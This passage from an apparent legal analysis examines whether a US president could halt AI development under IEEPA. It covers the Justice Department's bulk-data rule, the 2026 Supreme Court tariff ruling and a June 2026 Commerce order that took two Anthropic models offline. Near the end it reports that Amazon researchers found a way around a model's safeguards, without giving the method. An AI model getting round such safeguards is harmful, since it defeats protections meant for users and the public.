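An ambitious administration might cite the last item in the act's list of covered deals, "any other transaction identified by the Secretary". Read alone, those words could cover an American lab's contract for computing power. But courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the items before it, and the earlier items are all investments with a link to a country of concern. Treasury would also have to explain why Congress would put a power over the whole American AI industry in a law about investing in China.

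## Restricting foreign access to Americans' sensitive data

A Justice Department rule limits what American companies can do with data about Americans, such as medical records and phone locations. Like the outbound investment rule, it is based on IEEPA, but it affects a company's internal affairs more. Since the rule took effect on April 8, 2025, a company that holds such data may have to change whom it hires for certain jobs, who can open certain files, and what it puts in contracts with European customers.

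### Executive Order 14117

The rule carries out *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024), signed on February 28, 2024. In it, Biden cited IEEPA and expanded the emergency that Trump had declared over technology supply chains in 2019. He found that certain countries were trying to obtain Americans' data in bulk and that this threat came wholly or substantially from abroad. He told the attorney general to ban or restrict deals that would give those countries access to the data.

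Biden expanded the emergency, which had concerned foreign technology coming into the United States, because he was worried about data leaving the country. The Department of Justice's final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), explains that the emergency's earlier orders did not broadly allow the government to restrict data sales. Those orders would be no better suited to halting AI development, so a president would probably have to expand the emergency again or declare a new one.

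The threat in this case is easy to describe as foreign, even though the sellers are American. The department cited a November 2024 investigation by the magazine WIRED, whose reporters bought phone location data from an American broker. They could track as many as 189 devices inside a German air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. A hostile government could have bought the same data. The department added that AI makes large datasets more dangerous because it helps governments pick out people to target with propaganda.

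The department published the rule on January 8, 2025, as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Trump took office twelve days later and kept the rule. In April, his Justice Department described the program as "effectively export controls" on data in *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025). Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche asked why a foreign adversary would steal data "when you can just buy it on the open market".

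### Which data and which people the rule covers

The rule covers six kinds of data once a company gives a foreign party access to enough of it.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Genetic data, and related data such as large-scale analyses of a person's proteins | 100 people for genetic data, 1,000 for the rest |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
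| Locations accurate to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

A company has to add up its deals with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. Removing names or encrypting the data makes no difference, because the department believes buyers can often identify people by combining datasets.

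There is no minimum for government-related data, which includes precise locations in certain sensitive areas and any sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government employees.

China, again with Hong Kong and Macau, is a country of concern, and so are Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule restricts deals with all six governments and with "covered persons", who fall into four groups:

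- foreign companies that are organized or mainly based in one of those countries, or that its government or other covered persons own at least half of;
- foreigners who work for one of those governments or companies;
- foreigners who live mainly in one of those countries;
- anyone the attorney general designates, for example for acting on behalf of one of those countries.

Where a person lives usually matters more than their nationality. A Chinese citizen in California is a US person, as they would be under the proposed cloud rule. A Russian citizen living in France is a covered person only if they work for one of those governments or companies, or if the attorney general designates them.

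### Banned deals and restricted deals

Americans may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person. The department calls this "data brokerage", but the ban also applies to companies whose main business is something else. For example, an American company breaks the rule if it knowingly puts a tracking tool in its app that passes bulk user data to a Chinese-owned social media company for targeted advertising.

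The rule also bans any covered deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genetic or related data, or to human samples from which someone could derive it. The ban extends to employment, so a genetic-testing company may not employ IT staff in China who can access its customers' genetic data.

Both bans apply only to deals that involve payment or something else of value. An American scientist can send bulk genetic data to a co-author in China if neither side pays for it, but cannot accept a Chinese university's grant that requires sharing the data.

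The rule restricts but does not ban vendor contracts, employment contracts, and investments in American companies or real estate. Under *§ 202.401 Authorization to conduct restricted transactions*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an American company may make such a deal only if it meets set security requirements. The rule exempts passive investments that give the investor less than 10 percent of the company and no seat on its board.

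Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, list what a company must do to make a restricted deal:

1. It must follow security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which are designed to keep covered persons from getting at the data.
2. It must write a compliance program based on its own risks and keep it up to date.
3. It must have an independent audit every year.
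4. It must keep complete records of each deal for at least ten years.

The department gave companies until October 6, 2025, to comply with the program and audit duties, but the bans and security requirements took effect in April. It refused to exempt existing contracts, so a company that had signed a five-year agreement with a Chinese data-storage firm in 2023, for example, had to secure the data or stop giving the firm access to it.

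### Contract terms for buyers in friendly countries

An American company that sells bulk data to a buyer in Germany must also include a contract term that forbids the buyer to resell the data to a country of concern or a covered person. The company must report any known or suspected breach of that term to the Justice Department within 14 days of learning of it.

This is a broad use of IEEPA, because neither party needs any connection to China or another country of concern. But the buyer is still foreign, and the sale can go ahead once the contract includes the term. The same company could sell the data to a buyer in Ohio without the term.

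### An AI developer hires an engineer in Beijing

Suppose a developer in Boston holds health records on two million Americans, 200 times the threshold, and uses them to train a model that helps doctors make diagnoses. It wants to hire a Chinese software engineer who lives in Beijing. The engineer is a covered person because they live in China. Hiring them as an independent contractor would be a vendor agreement, which is subject to the same restrictions.

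The developer then has to consider what the job involves. The rule restricts the contract if the engineer would prepare the training data, but not if the engineer would only design the company's website and could not access the records. eCFR's *§ 202.217 Employment agreement* gives a similar example, in which an American financial company hires a data scientist in a country of concern to build an AI personal assistant. The job comes with administrator rights that would let the scientist download customers' financial data, so the company must meet the security requirements.

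The Boston developer might therefore keep the records on a system that the engineer cannot open and give the engineer artificial ones for testing. It would also need the compliance program, the yearly audit and the ten-year record-keeping. It could not avoid those duties by arguing that its safeguards had removed the engineer's access, because the rule defines access without regard to safeguards.

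If the records include genetic test results from more than 100 people and the job involves access to them, no safeguards would make the contract legal. The developer would have to change the job or hire someone else, such as a Chinese citizen living in Toronto, unless the Beijing engineer moved to Boston and became a US person under the rule. A short trip to Boston to collect the data and take it back to China would count as evasion.

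To comply with Part 202, the developer has to control who sees the data, but its American staff can keep training on all two million records. Part 202 does not require them to notify anyone, undergo an audit or limit how much computing they use, though other laws, such as those on medical privacy, may apply. The developer can also sell the finished model to American hospitals.

### AI models that reveal their training data

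In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern develops a chatbot in the United States and trains it on Americans' sensitive data. Users can get the chatbot to reproduce health data from its training. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The department treats the parent's subscription as a banned sale of data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that the parent could extract the health data.

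In the example, the violation is giving covered persons access to a model that leaks Americans' health data. The example does not treat training on that data as a violation, even though the subsidiary has a foreign owner. The subsidiary could presumably continue its business by fixing the leak or refusing subscriptions to its parent and other covered persons. If the Boston developer's model had the same flaw, the developer could not sell access to a customer in Beijing and would probably need the resale term in its contract with a customer in Berlin.

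In another example, an American gambling company trains an algorithm on personal data to find impulsive users. A Chinese-owned company in the United States licenses the algorithm so that its parent can extract the data. The department counts the Chinese-owned company's deal with its parent as evasion. In a third example, an American self-driving car company may not sell its cars' location data to its parent in a country of concern to help the parent develop AI.

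A model's capabilities do not affect whether the rule applies in any of these cases. A highly capable model would raise no problem if it could not reveal covered data, but even a simple model could raise one by repeating patients' records. A Chinese fund could buy a large stake in an American AI startup without triggering the rule if the startup held no covered data, though the government might still review the purchase as a foreign takeover. Because the bans apply only to deals for something of value, a lab that gave away its model's weights might fall outside the rule even if the model revealed covered data.

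### What the Justice Department said about its authority

The department copied IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement into its definition of a "transaction". It defined an interest as broadly as Commerce does in its supply-chain rules, and property to include services and contracts of any kind. Under these definitions, a Chinese company that signs a contract for American data easily has an interest in property.

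One commenter wanted the ban on data sales to apply only if the buyer gained a right or interest in the data. The department refused because this would "effectively give adversarial nations unfettered access" to the data. That is a policy reason, and it leaves open how far IEEPA extends. The question matters little for this rule, because a banned sale already has a foreign or designated buyer. It would matter much more for an order against an American lab training a model for itself.

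The department came closest to stating a limit in an example about advertising. In it, an American app company gives its users' data to an American advertising exchange, which passes the data to advertisers in a country of concern. The exchange violates the rule, but the app company's dealing with the exchange "would not be a transaction because it is between U.S. persons".

Opponents of an AI halt could argue from this example that if an American company can hand data to another American company that then sends it to China, training a model in Texas should not become a foreign transaction just because China might later steal the model. The government could reply that the department was interpreting its own rule, not setting the outer limits of IEEPA, and that under the rule, examples do not change its meaning. American companies still cannot pass data through each other to get around the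 rule, because it separately bans evasion.

The department took a similar position when a commenter complained about companies selling people's data within the United States without consent or compensation. It replied that the order and the rule do not address "purely domestic transactions between U.S. persons", such as collecting, processing or using data inside the country. The Senate committee used almost the same words in 1977 to describe what IEEPA would not cover. The department did not mention the committee, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

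Other commenters asked for an exemption when people consent to a country of concern having their data. The department refused because the danger comes from many individual choices combined, and it noted that export controls do not let companies decide whether to sell sensitive technology to an adversary. Supporters of a halt argue similarly that a lab's decision to train a dangerous model puts everyone at risk. But the department used that reasoning to restrict access by listed countries and their associates, and the reasoning alone would not meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat.

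A commenter also argued that Congress had made the emergency unnecessary by passing the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which restricts data brokers. The department answered that the act is narrower and that no court can review the president's declaration of an emergency. Even if courts can't review the declaration, they can still review the measures taken under it, as Judge Beetlestone did in 2020.

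### A narrow reading of the exception for information

IEEPA bars the president from regulating imports and exports of "informational materials", and a dataset is information in the ordinary sense. The department limited the exception to "expressive material", such as books, films and artworks, and excluded data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". On this view, the exception covers a film about heart disease but not a spreadsheet of patients' blood pressure.

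The department also excluded material that does not fully exist when the parties make their deal. A dataset that an American company assembles to a Chinese buyer's specifications would therefore be unprotected, and so would a service that links several existing databases to the same individuals.

The word "expressive" does not appear in IEEPA's exception, and a court could reject the department's reading. The 2020 rulings on TikTok give little guidance because its videos were obviously expressive. If a court did accept the reading, the exception would probably not protect model weights either, since weights are numbers that make a program work. That would make it easier for a president to restrict exports of an American model. It would not help much in halting a training run inside the United States, because the government would still have to find a foreign interest in the run.

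### Designating an American company

An American company is not normally a covered person, even if someone in Venezuela owns half of it. But the attorney general can designate "any person, wherever located", including an American company. The grounds include being controlled by a country of concern, acting for one, and knowingly causing a violation of the rule.

Designation can bring deals between two American companies under the rule. In one of the department's examples, a designated American company with an owner based in a country of concern opens a data center in the United States. Other American companies must meet the security requirements before they store bulk sensitive data there, even though the data stays in the country.

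A government could most easily use Part 202 against an American AI lab through the power to designate. If a lab knowingly sold medical records to a Chinese company, the attorney general could designate the lab. Other American companies could then no longer sell it bulk sensitive data, and they would need the safeguards in place before hiring it for work involving such data. A lab that relied on hospitals for its training data might have to abandon a medical model.

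The lab could still train on other data, and Part 202 would not cut off its chips, electricity or staff. The department would also have trouble identifying a foreign interest in a contract between two American-owned companies, since it has said that a dealing between US persons is not a transaction. It might cite the orders that presidents have issued under IEEPA since 2001 to freeze American citizens' property, but those orders targeted people for their part in a foreign emergency. A lab that the government considered dangerous only because of its research would not fit any of the grounds for designation.

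### Guidance, enforcement and lawsuits

The Department of Justice estimated that the rule would cost $459 million a year and directly affect about 3,000 companies that sell data and 1,500 that make restricted deals. On April 11, 2025, it issued a compliance guide, answers to common questions and a policy of limited enforcement for the first 90 days, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Additional Guidance as Data Security Program Enters Into Effect* (2025). In the guide, the department advises companies to find out how they use and market their data and whether they make deals that the rule covers. Companies can ask for an advisory opinion, or for a license to make a deal that the rule would otherwise forbid.

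Violations carry IEEPA's usual penalties. One commenter called the maximum prison term "quite punitive", but the department kept it for consistency with other IEEPA programs. Before imposing a civil penalty, the department must consider any written reply from the company. The company can challenge the penalty in federal district court, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 202.1303 Penalty imposition* (2025).

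The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under the rule yet. Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that enforcement was "active", but they did not name a case the department had brought. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the 2024 act on data brokers, has been more visible. On February 9, 2026, it sent letters to 13 companies reminding them of their duties under the act, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). The commission had found that the companies were offering information on whether people were in the armed forces.

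Private plaintiffs have also started using the Justice Department's rule, even though it gives individuals no right to sue. They sue under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal law against intercepting messages. The Act usually lets a company intercept a communication if one party consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The plaintiffs argue that advertising companies intercepted their data to send it to businesses linked to countries of concern, and that breaking the Justice Department's rule counts as the crime or tort.

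On June 16, 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss such a claim in *Baker v. Index Exchange*. The ruling let the case continue but did not establish that the company had broken the rule. In August, a similar case against the advertising company Xandr was awaiting a hearing in California, where a court had also combined a suit against Google with related ones. Any of these defendants could argue that the rule goes beyond what IEEPA allows, so a dispute over online advertising might give a court its first chance to decide whether the department's reading of the law is correct.

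## The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling and what it leaves of the law

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026), concerned taxes on imports, so it did not decide whether a president could halt AI development. But several of the justices' seven opinions discuss what IEEPA lets a president do to American companies.

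### The tariffs and the lawsuits

In early 2025 Trump used IEEPA to announce two sets of tariffs. The first, a response to drug trafficking, put 25 percent on most imports from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most imports from China. The second, a response to trade deficits, put at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. Trump changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026).

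Two small businesses challenged the tariffs in a federal district court in Washington, D.C., while five other small businesses and 12 states challenged them in the Court of International Trade. Both groups won, and the Supreme Court took the cases together. It upheld the ruling in the trade court case and ordered the district court suit dismissed, because only the trade court can hear challenges to tariffs of this kind. A halt to AI development is not a tariff, so an AI lab could probably challenge one in an ordinary district court, as TikTok did with the restrictions imposed on it in 2020.

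The lower courts let the government keep collecting the tariffs during the appeals, so they stayed in force for about a year. But TikTok won its injunctions before the bans took effect. If judges treated an order to halt AI development like the tariffs, it could last a year before they struck it down, which might be long enough to achieve much of what its supporters wanted.

### How the justices divided

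| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Did they apply the major questions doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No, because ordinary reading gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, because IEEPA was clear enough and the doctrine does not cover foreign affairs |

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and five justices joined the parts that interpret IEEPA's words. Three justices, including Roberts, supported his discussion of the major questions doctrine, the principle that courts want clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast importance. The Congressional Research Service explains that only the parts with majority support are binding.

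### Why regulating does not include taxing

Trump based the tariffs on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. Roberts answered that many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate securities trading but cannot tax it. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

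The government also argued that a president who can prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. The majority replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers because they raise revenue.

The ruling would also limit measures milder than a halt. The majority found that none of the powers listed in IEEPA allows the president to raise revenue, so a president could not use the law to slow AI by charging labs for each unit of computing they use. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that IEEPA lets the president require licenses, and that license fees can amount to tariffs. The majority did not say whether such fees remain legal. A free license that required safety tests would avoid the problem because it would raise no revenue.

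### "Controlling domestic actors"

The majority opinion bears most directly on American firms where it describes the nine verbs in IEEPA's main clause, which include "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit". Roberts wrote that each lets the president do something distinct in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

Six justices therefore agreed that IEEPA can control American companies. Supporters of a halt could add that the leading labs engage in foreign commerce whenever they sell subscriptions abroad. But the phrase about foreign commerce has at least two possible meanings. The president might be able to control only a company's foreign commerce, or he might be able to control the whole company if it does even a little foreign commerce.

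Roberts's examples favor the narrower meaning. One was a 2001 order blocking imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, and another was a 1995 order against dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Under the diamond order, an American jeweler had to stop buying the rebels' diamonds but could keep selling other stones. But the sentence is weak support for either side, because Roberts wrote it to explain why "regulate" does not mean "tax", not to define how far the law reaches.

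The majority declined to define "the metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports, because the case did not require it. It also did not define the limits of "prohibit", the verb most relevant to an order to halt AI development.

A lab's lawyers might also quote Roberts's statement, in his summary of the law, that the threat must originate "primarily" outside the United States. That is a stricter test than IEEPA's own wording, which requires only that a "substantial part" of the threat be foreign, and a substantial part can be less than half. But the statement comes from a background passage, and the ruling did not depend on it.

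### The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the workplace safety agency from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans, and in 2023 to stop the Biden administration from canceling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. In both cases the government had a plausible reading of a broad statute, but the Court required clearer authorization from Congress.

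Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, gave several reasons for treating the tariffs the same way. The power to tax belongs to Congress and is one of its most important powers. In half a century, no earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs. The stakes were also enormous, since the government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and said they could support trade deals worth $15 trillion.

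Roberts was also troubled by how little would restrain the president. On the government's view, the president could gain the power by declaring an emergency, no court could review that declaration, and Congress would need a veto-proof majority to end the emergency. Kavanaugh objected that either house can refuse to fund the enforcement of an order it dislikes. Cutting funds might work better against tariffs, which officials have to collect, than against a halt, which a lab would probably obey to avoid the penalties.

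The government asked the Court not to apply the doctrine to emergency laws. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson wrote that in 1952, when the Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. For these three justices, a president could not avoid the doctrine by saying that AI was too urgent to wait for Congress.

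Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the president no peacetime tariff power of his own. He left open whether an exception might cover other foreign affairs powers, writing "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch added that the doctrine may have less force when a statute overlaps with the president's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. A president might claim such an overlap for an order against foreign spies in a lab, but would find it harder to claim one for an order that stopped the lab's American staff from training a model.

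Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about how strict the doctrine is. Gorsuch wants Congress to authorize extraordinary powers in specific language, to protect Congress's role as lawmaker. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading words in context, so "less obvious" clues can be enough. In the student debt case, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not think this covered two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. If an order to halt AI development came before the Court, Barrett would probably ask whether a reasonable reader would expect a law about foreign property to let the president shut down American research.

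### What the other justices said about bans

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, counted 99 possible actions in IEEPA's main clause, which combines nine verbs with 11 objects such as "use", "transfer" and "importation". She wrote that a tariff would be the only one to raise revenue, while the rest let the president restrict or control foreign commerce.

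Prohibiting the use of property is one of the 99 combinations of verb and object, so under Kagan's method a president would have the wording needed for a halt. But she described all the objects as transactions "involving foreign property", so a president would still have to persuade her that an American lab's training run was one. She also considers whether Congress has ever delegated a similar power or would be likely to, and this consideration would probably count against a halt.

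Jackson wrote separately that the Court should consult the committee reports that accompanied IEEPA. She concluded from them that Congress wanted to let presidents freeze and control foreign property. The Senate committee's 1977 statement about purely domestic transactions could help a lab persuade her. It would help less with Kavanaugh, who said he cited a committee report only to show what members of Congress knew in 1977, not to determine what the law means.

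Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, discusses embargoes the most. Kavanaugh noted that nobody disputed the president's power to block all imports from China in an emergency, and thought it made little sense to deny the president "even a $1 tariff" on the same goods. He also warned that Roberts's approach might rule out import quotas, since those too depend on the word "regulate". If he is right, that approach could threaten other IEEPA measures that do not raise money.

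A defender of a halt could answer the lack of precedent as Kavanaugh did, by arguing that IEEPA was not "a use-it-or-lose-it source of emergency authority". But Kavanaugh was defending a power that he believed Richard Nixon had used in 1971 under the older Trading with the Enemy Act. A halt has no comparable modern example, and Congress had to ratify Roosevelt's 1933 bank holiday after the fact.

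Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine might not cover an order to halt AI development. He reasoned that the tariffs fell within the exception partly because they "do not apply to goods produced in America". Much of his argument depends on older cases that let Congress delegate power more freely over external than internal affairs. Outside foreign affairs he calls himself "a strong proponent" of the doctrine, so he could apply it to an order against an American lab.

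Thomas's separate dissent is even less reassuring for supporters of a halt. He argued that Congress may give the president broad power over foreign trade because importing is a privilege, but may not give away the power to make rules for taking away life, liberty or property, even in unambiguous language. His example of a power Congress must keep was the regulation of trade between states, with fines or prison for violations. An order that made it a crime for a Texas lab to use its own computers looks much more like that kind of regulation than like a tariff. Thomas could therefore vote against a halt even if he thought IEEPA's words allowed it.

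Thomas cited one early law that supporters of a halt order might find useful, because it gave a president broad power to stop Americans' business. In 1794 Congress let George Washington hold every ship in American ports, including American-owned ships, whenever Congress was not in session and he thought public safety required it. But Thomas presented this as a power over foreign commerce, and Congress had granted it expressly.

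### A halt that relies on "prohibit"

A president could base an order to halt AI development on IEEPA's power to "prohibit" the "use" of property, without relying on a broad reading of "regulate". The Court's holding on taxes therefore does not rule out such an order. Gorsuch wrote that IEEPA allows "greater restrictions" than tariffs, because the president can nullify, prevent and void imports.

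One of Gorsuch's historical examples is an 1857 Alabama case about a town that had the power to license liquor sellers and set the price of a license at $1,000. The court held that this amounted to a ban, and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit. Unlike the town's licensing power, the president's power under IEEPA does include the power to prohibit.

IEEPA lets the president prohibit dealings only in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would probably concentrate on that limit. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, the president could shut down almost any large American company in an emergency. The three justices would ask where Congress had clearly granted that power. The government would point to the broad words "any interest", but Gorsuch and Roberts treat broad language as a reason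 for caution when the claimed power is extraordinary.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both used four considerations from earlier cases to decide whether a statute is clear enough. They disagreed about the results for tariffs, but the same considerations can be applied to a halt:

- **Whether the power is new.** This counts against a halt. IEEPA dates from 1977, and as of 2024 the Congressional Research Service had found no president using it for a policy "primarily domestic in effect".
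- **How officials have read the law before.** This also counts against a halt. The Justice Department's data rule treats a dealing between two US persons as outside its definition of a transaction, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, not IEEPA, to get reports from American AI developers.
- **Whether the decision fits the official's usual role.** This could go either way. Responding to foreign threats is the president's job, but deciding which American research is too dangerous to continue is not a familiar part of it.
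- **Whether the power comes from an obscure provision.** This favors the president, because "prohibit" and "use" are in the main clause of a major law.

Kavanaugh also noted that the Court becomes more skeptical of a claimed power when Congress has "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to grant it. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence has been before Congress only since September, so its lack of progress means little so far. If Congress repeatedly rejected such bills, a halt by presidential order would become harder to defend.

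The size of the order would matter too. A halt across the whole industry would easily be important enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, while an order against one small lab might look more like the Kaspersky ban. But Roberts considered the breadth of the power Trump claimed as well as the tariffs themselves. If the government's argument for stopping a small lab would also apply to any company with a foreign investor, these justices would probably take that into account.

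The ruling also weakens an argument that Congress has quietly accepted broad use of IEEPA. That argument would rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the 1981 decision on the suspension of Americans' claims against Iran. The majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and stressed that even there, the Court had found no authority in IEEPA's terms for suspending the claims.

### Why the votes cannot simply carry over

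The 6–3 vote against the tariffs does not reliably predict how the justices would vote on a halt to AI development. All six justices in the majority relied on the difference between regulating and taxing, which a halt would not raise. Two of them, Kagan and Sotomayor, have also read broad statutes generously before, as in their dissents in the vaccine and student debt cases. Gorsuch accused Kagan and the justices who joined her of reading IEEPA more narrowly than the statutes in those cases. Kagan replied that she had used the same method and that the results differed because the statutes did.

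The dissenters defended restrictions on foreign goods at the border. Kavanaugh emphasized that IEEPA "is not a blank check" and listed the requirement of an unusual foreign threat among its limits. Under Thomas's theory, presidents have the most freedom over imports and perhaps the least over what Americans do with their own property.

The Court also did not decide the issues on which a halt would probably depend. Imported goods have an obvious foreign connection, so the justices did not have to decide how small a foreign interest can be for the law to apply. Nor did they rule on whether trade deficits were an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, or whether a court could overrule the president's judgment on that question. In a case about an American model, the lab would probably contest both the threat and the foreign interest.

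### After the ruling

The other IEEPA programs stayed in effect, including the cyber emergency and Treasury's investment rule. Both rely on powers that the majority left alone, and Roberts wrote that presidents had "regularly invoked IEEPA for other purposes". In June, a court let *Baker v. Index Exchange* continue, but this is only mild evidence that judges consider the Justice Department's data rule valid, because that court did not decide how far IEEPA extends.

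*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a Note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that judges should go further than the majority did. It contrasts older uses of IEEPA with newer ones. Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets to free American hostages, and George H.W. Bush embargoed Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Both were trying to change what foreigners did in a particular crisis, whereas Trump's tariffs were meant to revive American manufacturing.

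The Note argues that recent administrations present a policy to the public as a benefit to the domestic economy, then defend the same policy in court as foreign affairs, where they expect judges to defer. It recommends that courts apply the major questions doctrine to such policies and stop giving them special deference. Only three justices applied the doctrine in the tariff case, so this recommendation does not describe settled law.

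A halt would fit the Note's criticism because it would use a law about foreign threats to reshape an American industry. But it would resemble the older uses in that the danger would not be mainly economic, and the president might have real reasons for speed and secrecy, which the Note recognizes as traditional grounds for deference. Those grounds would be strongest if the government had evidence of an imminent foreign attack on a lab, and much weaker if the president simply believed the lab's research was too dangerous.

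The tariff ruling supports Ball and Frazier's doubts about using IEEPA to review new AI models, at least for a measure that covers every American developer, because at least three justices would demand clear authorization. It is much less of a threat to conditions on a lab's sales to foreign customers, since presidents have long used IEEPA to control similar transactions.

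## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about foreign nationals. Within hours, no one, including Americans, could use the company's two newest models. This is the closest the US government has come to ordering an AI halt. Commerce relied on export controls rather than IEEPA, but IEEPA was the legal basis for the export regulations for most of the period from 1990 to 2018, so the case helps show what IEEPA might support.

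### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

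At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" (News Times, 2026). That term covers nearly everyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

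Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the workaround mattered.

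In Rozenshtein's summary of the administration's side, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the flaw grave and said it could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls after the company refused. Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

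Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the flaw narrow. The company said the examples it had seen involved minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. After two weeks of further tests, it reported that several less capable models could match everything in Amazon's findings. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would prevent all leading labs from releasing new models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

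Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a commercial interest, and the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing office, later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original flaw was probably less serious than Sacks suggested, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

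In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce did not have to show any evidence to a judge, or even to Anthropic, before the models went offline.

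### How access returned, and on what terms

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the license requirement. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

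On June 30 Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

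Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced future models, a large amount of computing power for government testing, and staff for joint research.

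These terms had little to do with exports. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address Commerce's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Commerce seems to have used a restriction on foreigners' access to bargain over how an American company tests, protects and releases its models everywhere. Export law probably would not have let Commerce order most of those measures directly. A president who could make a similar threat under IEEPA might get a lab to slow down without having to defend a halt in court.

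### The "is informed" letter

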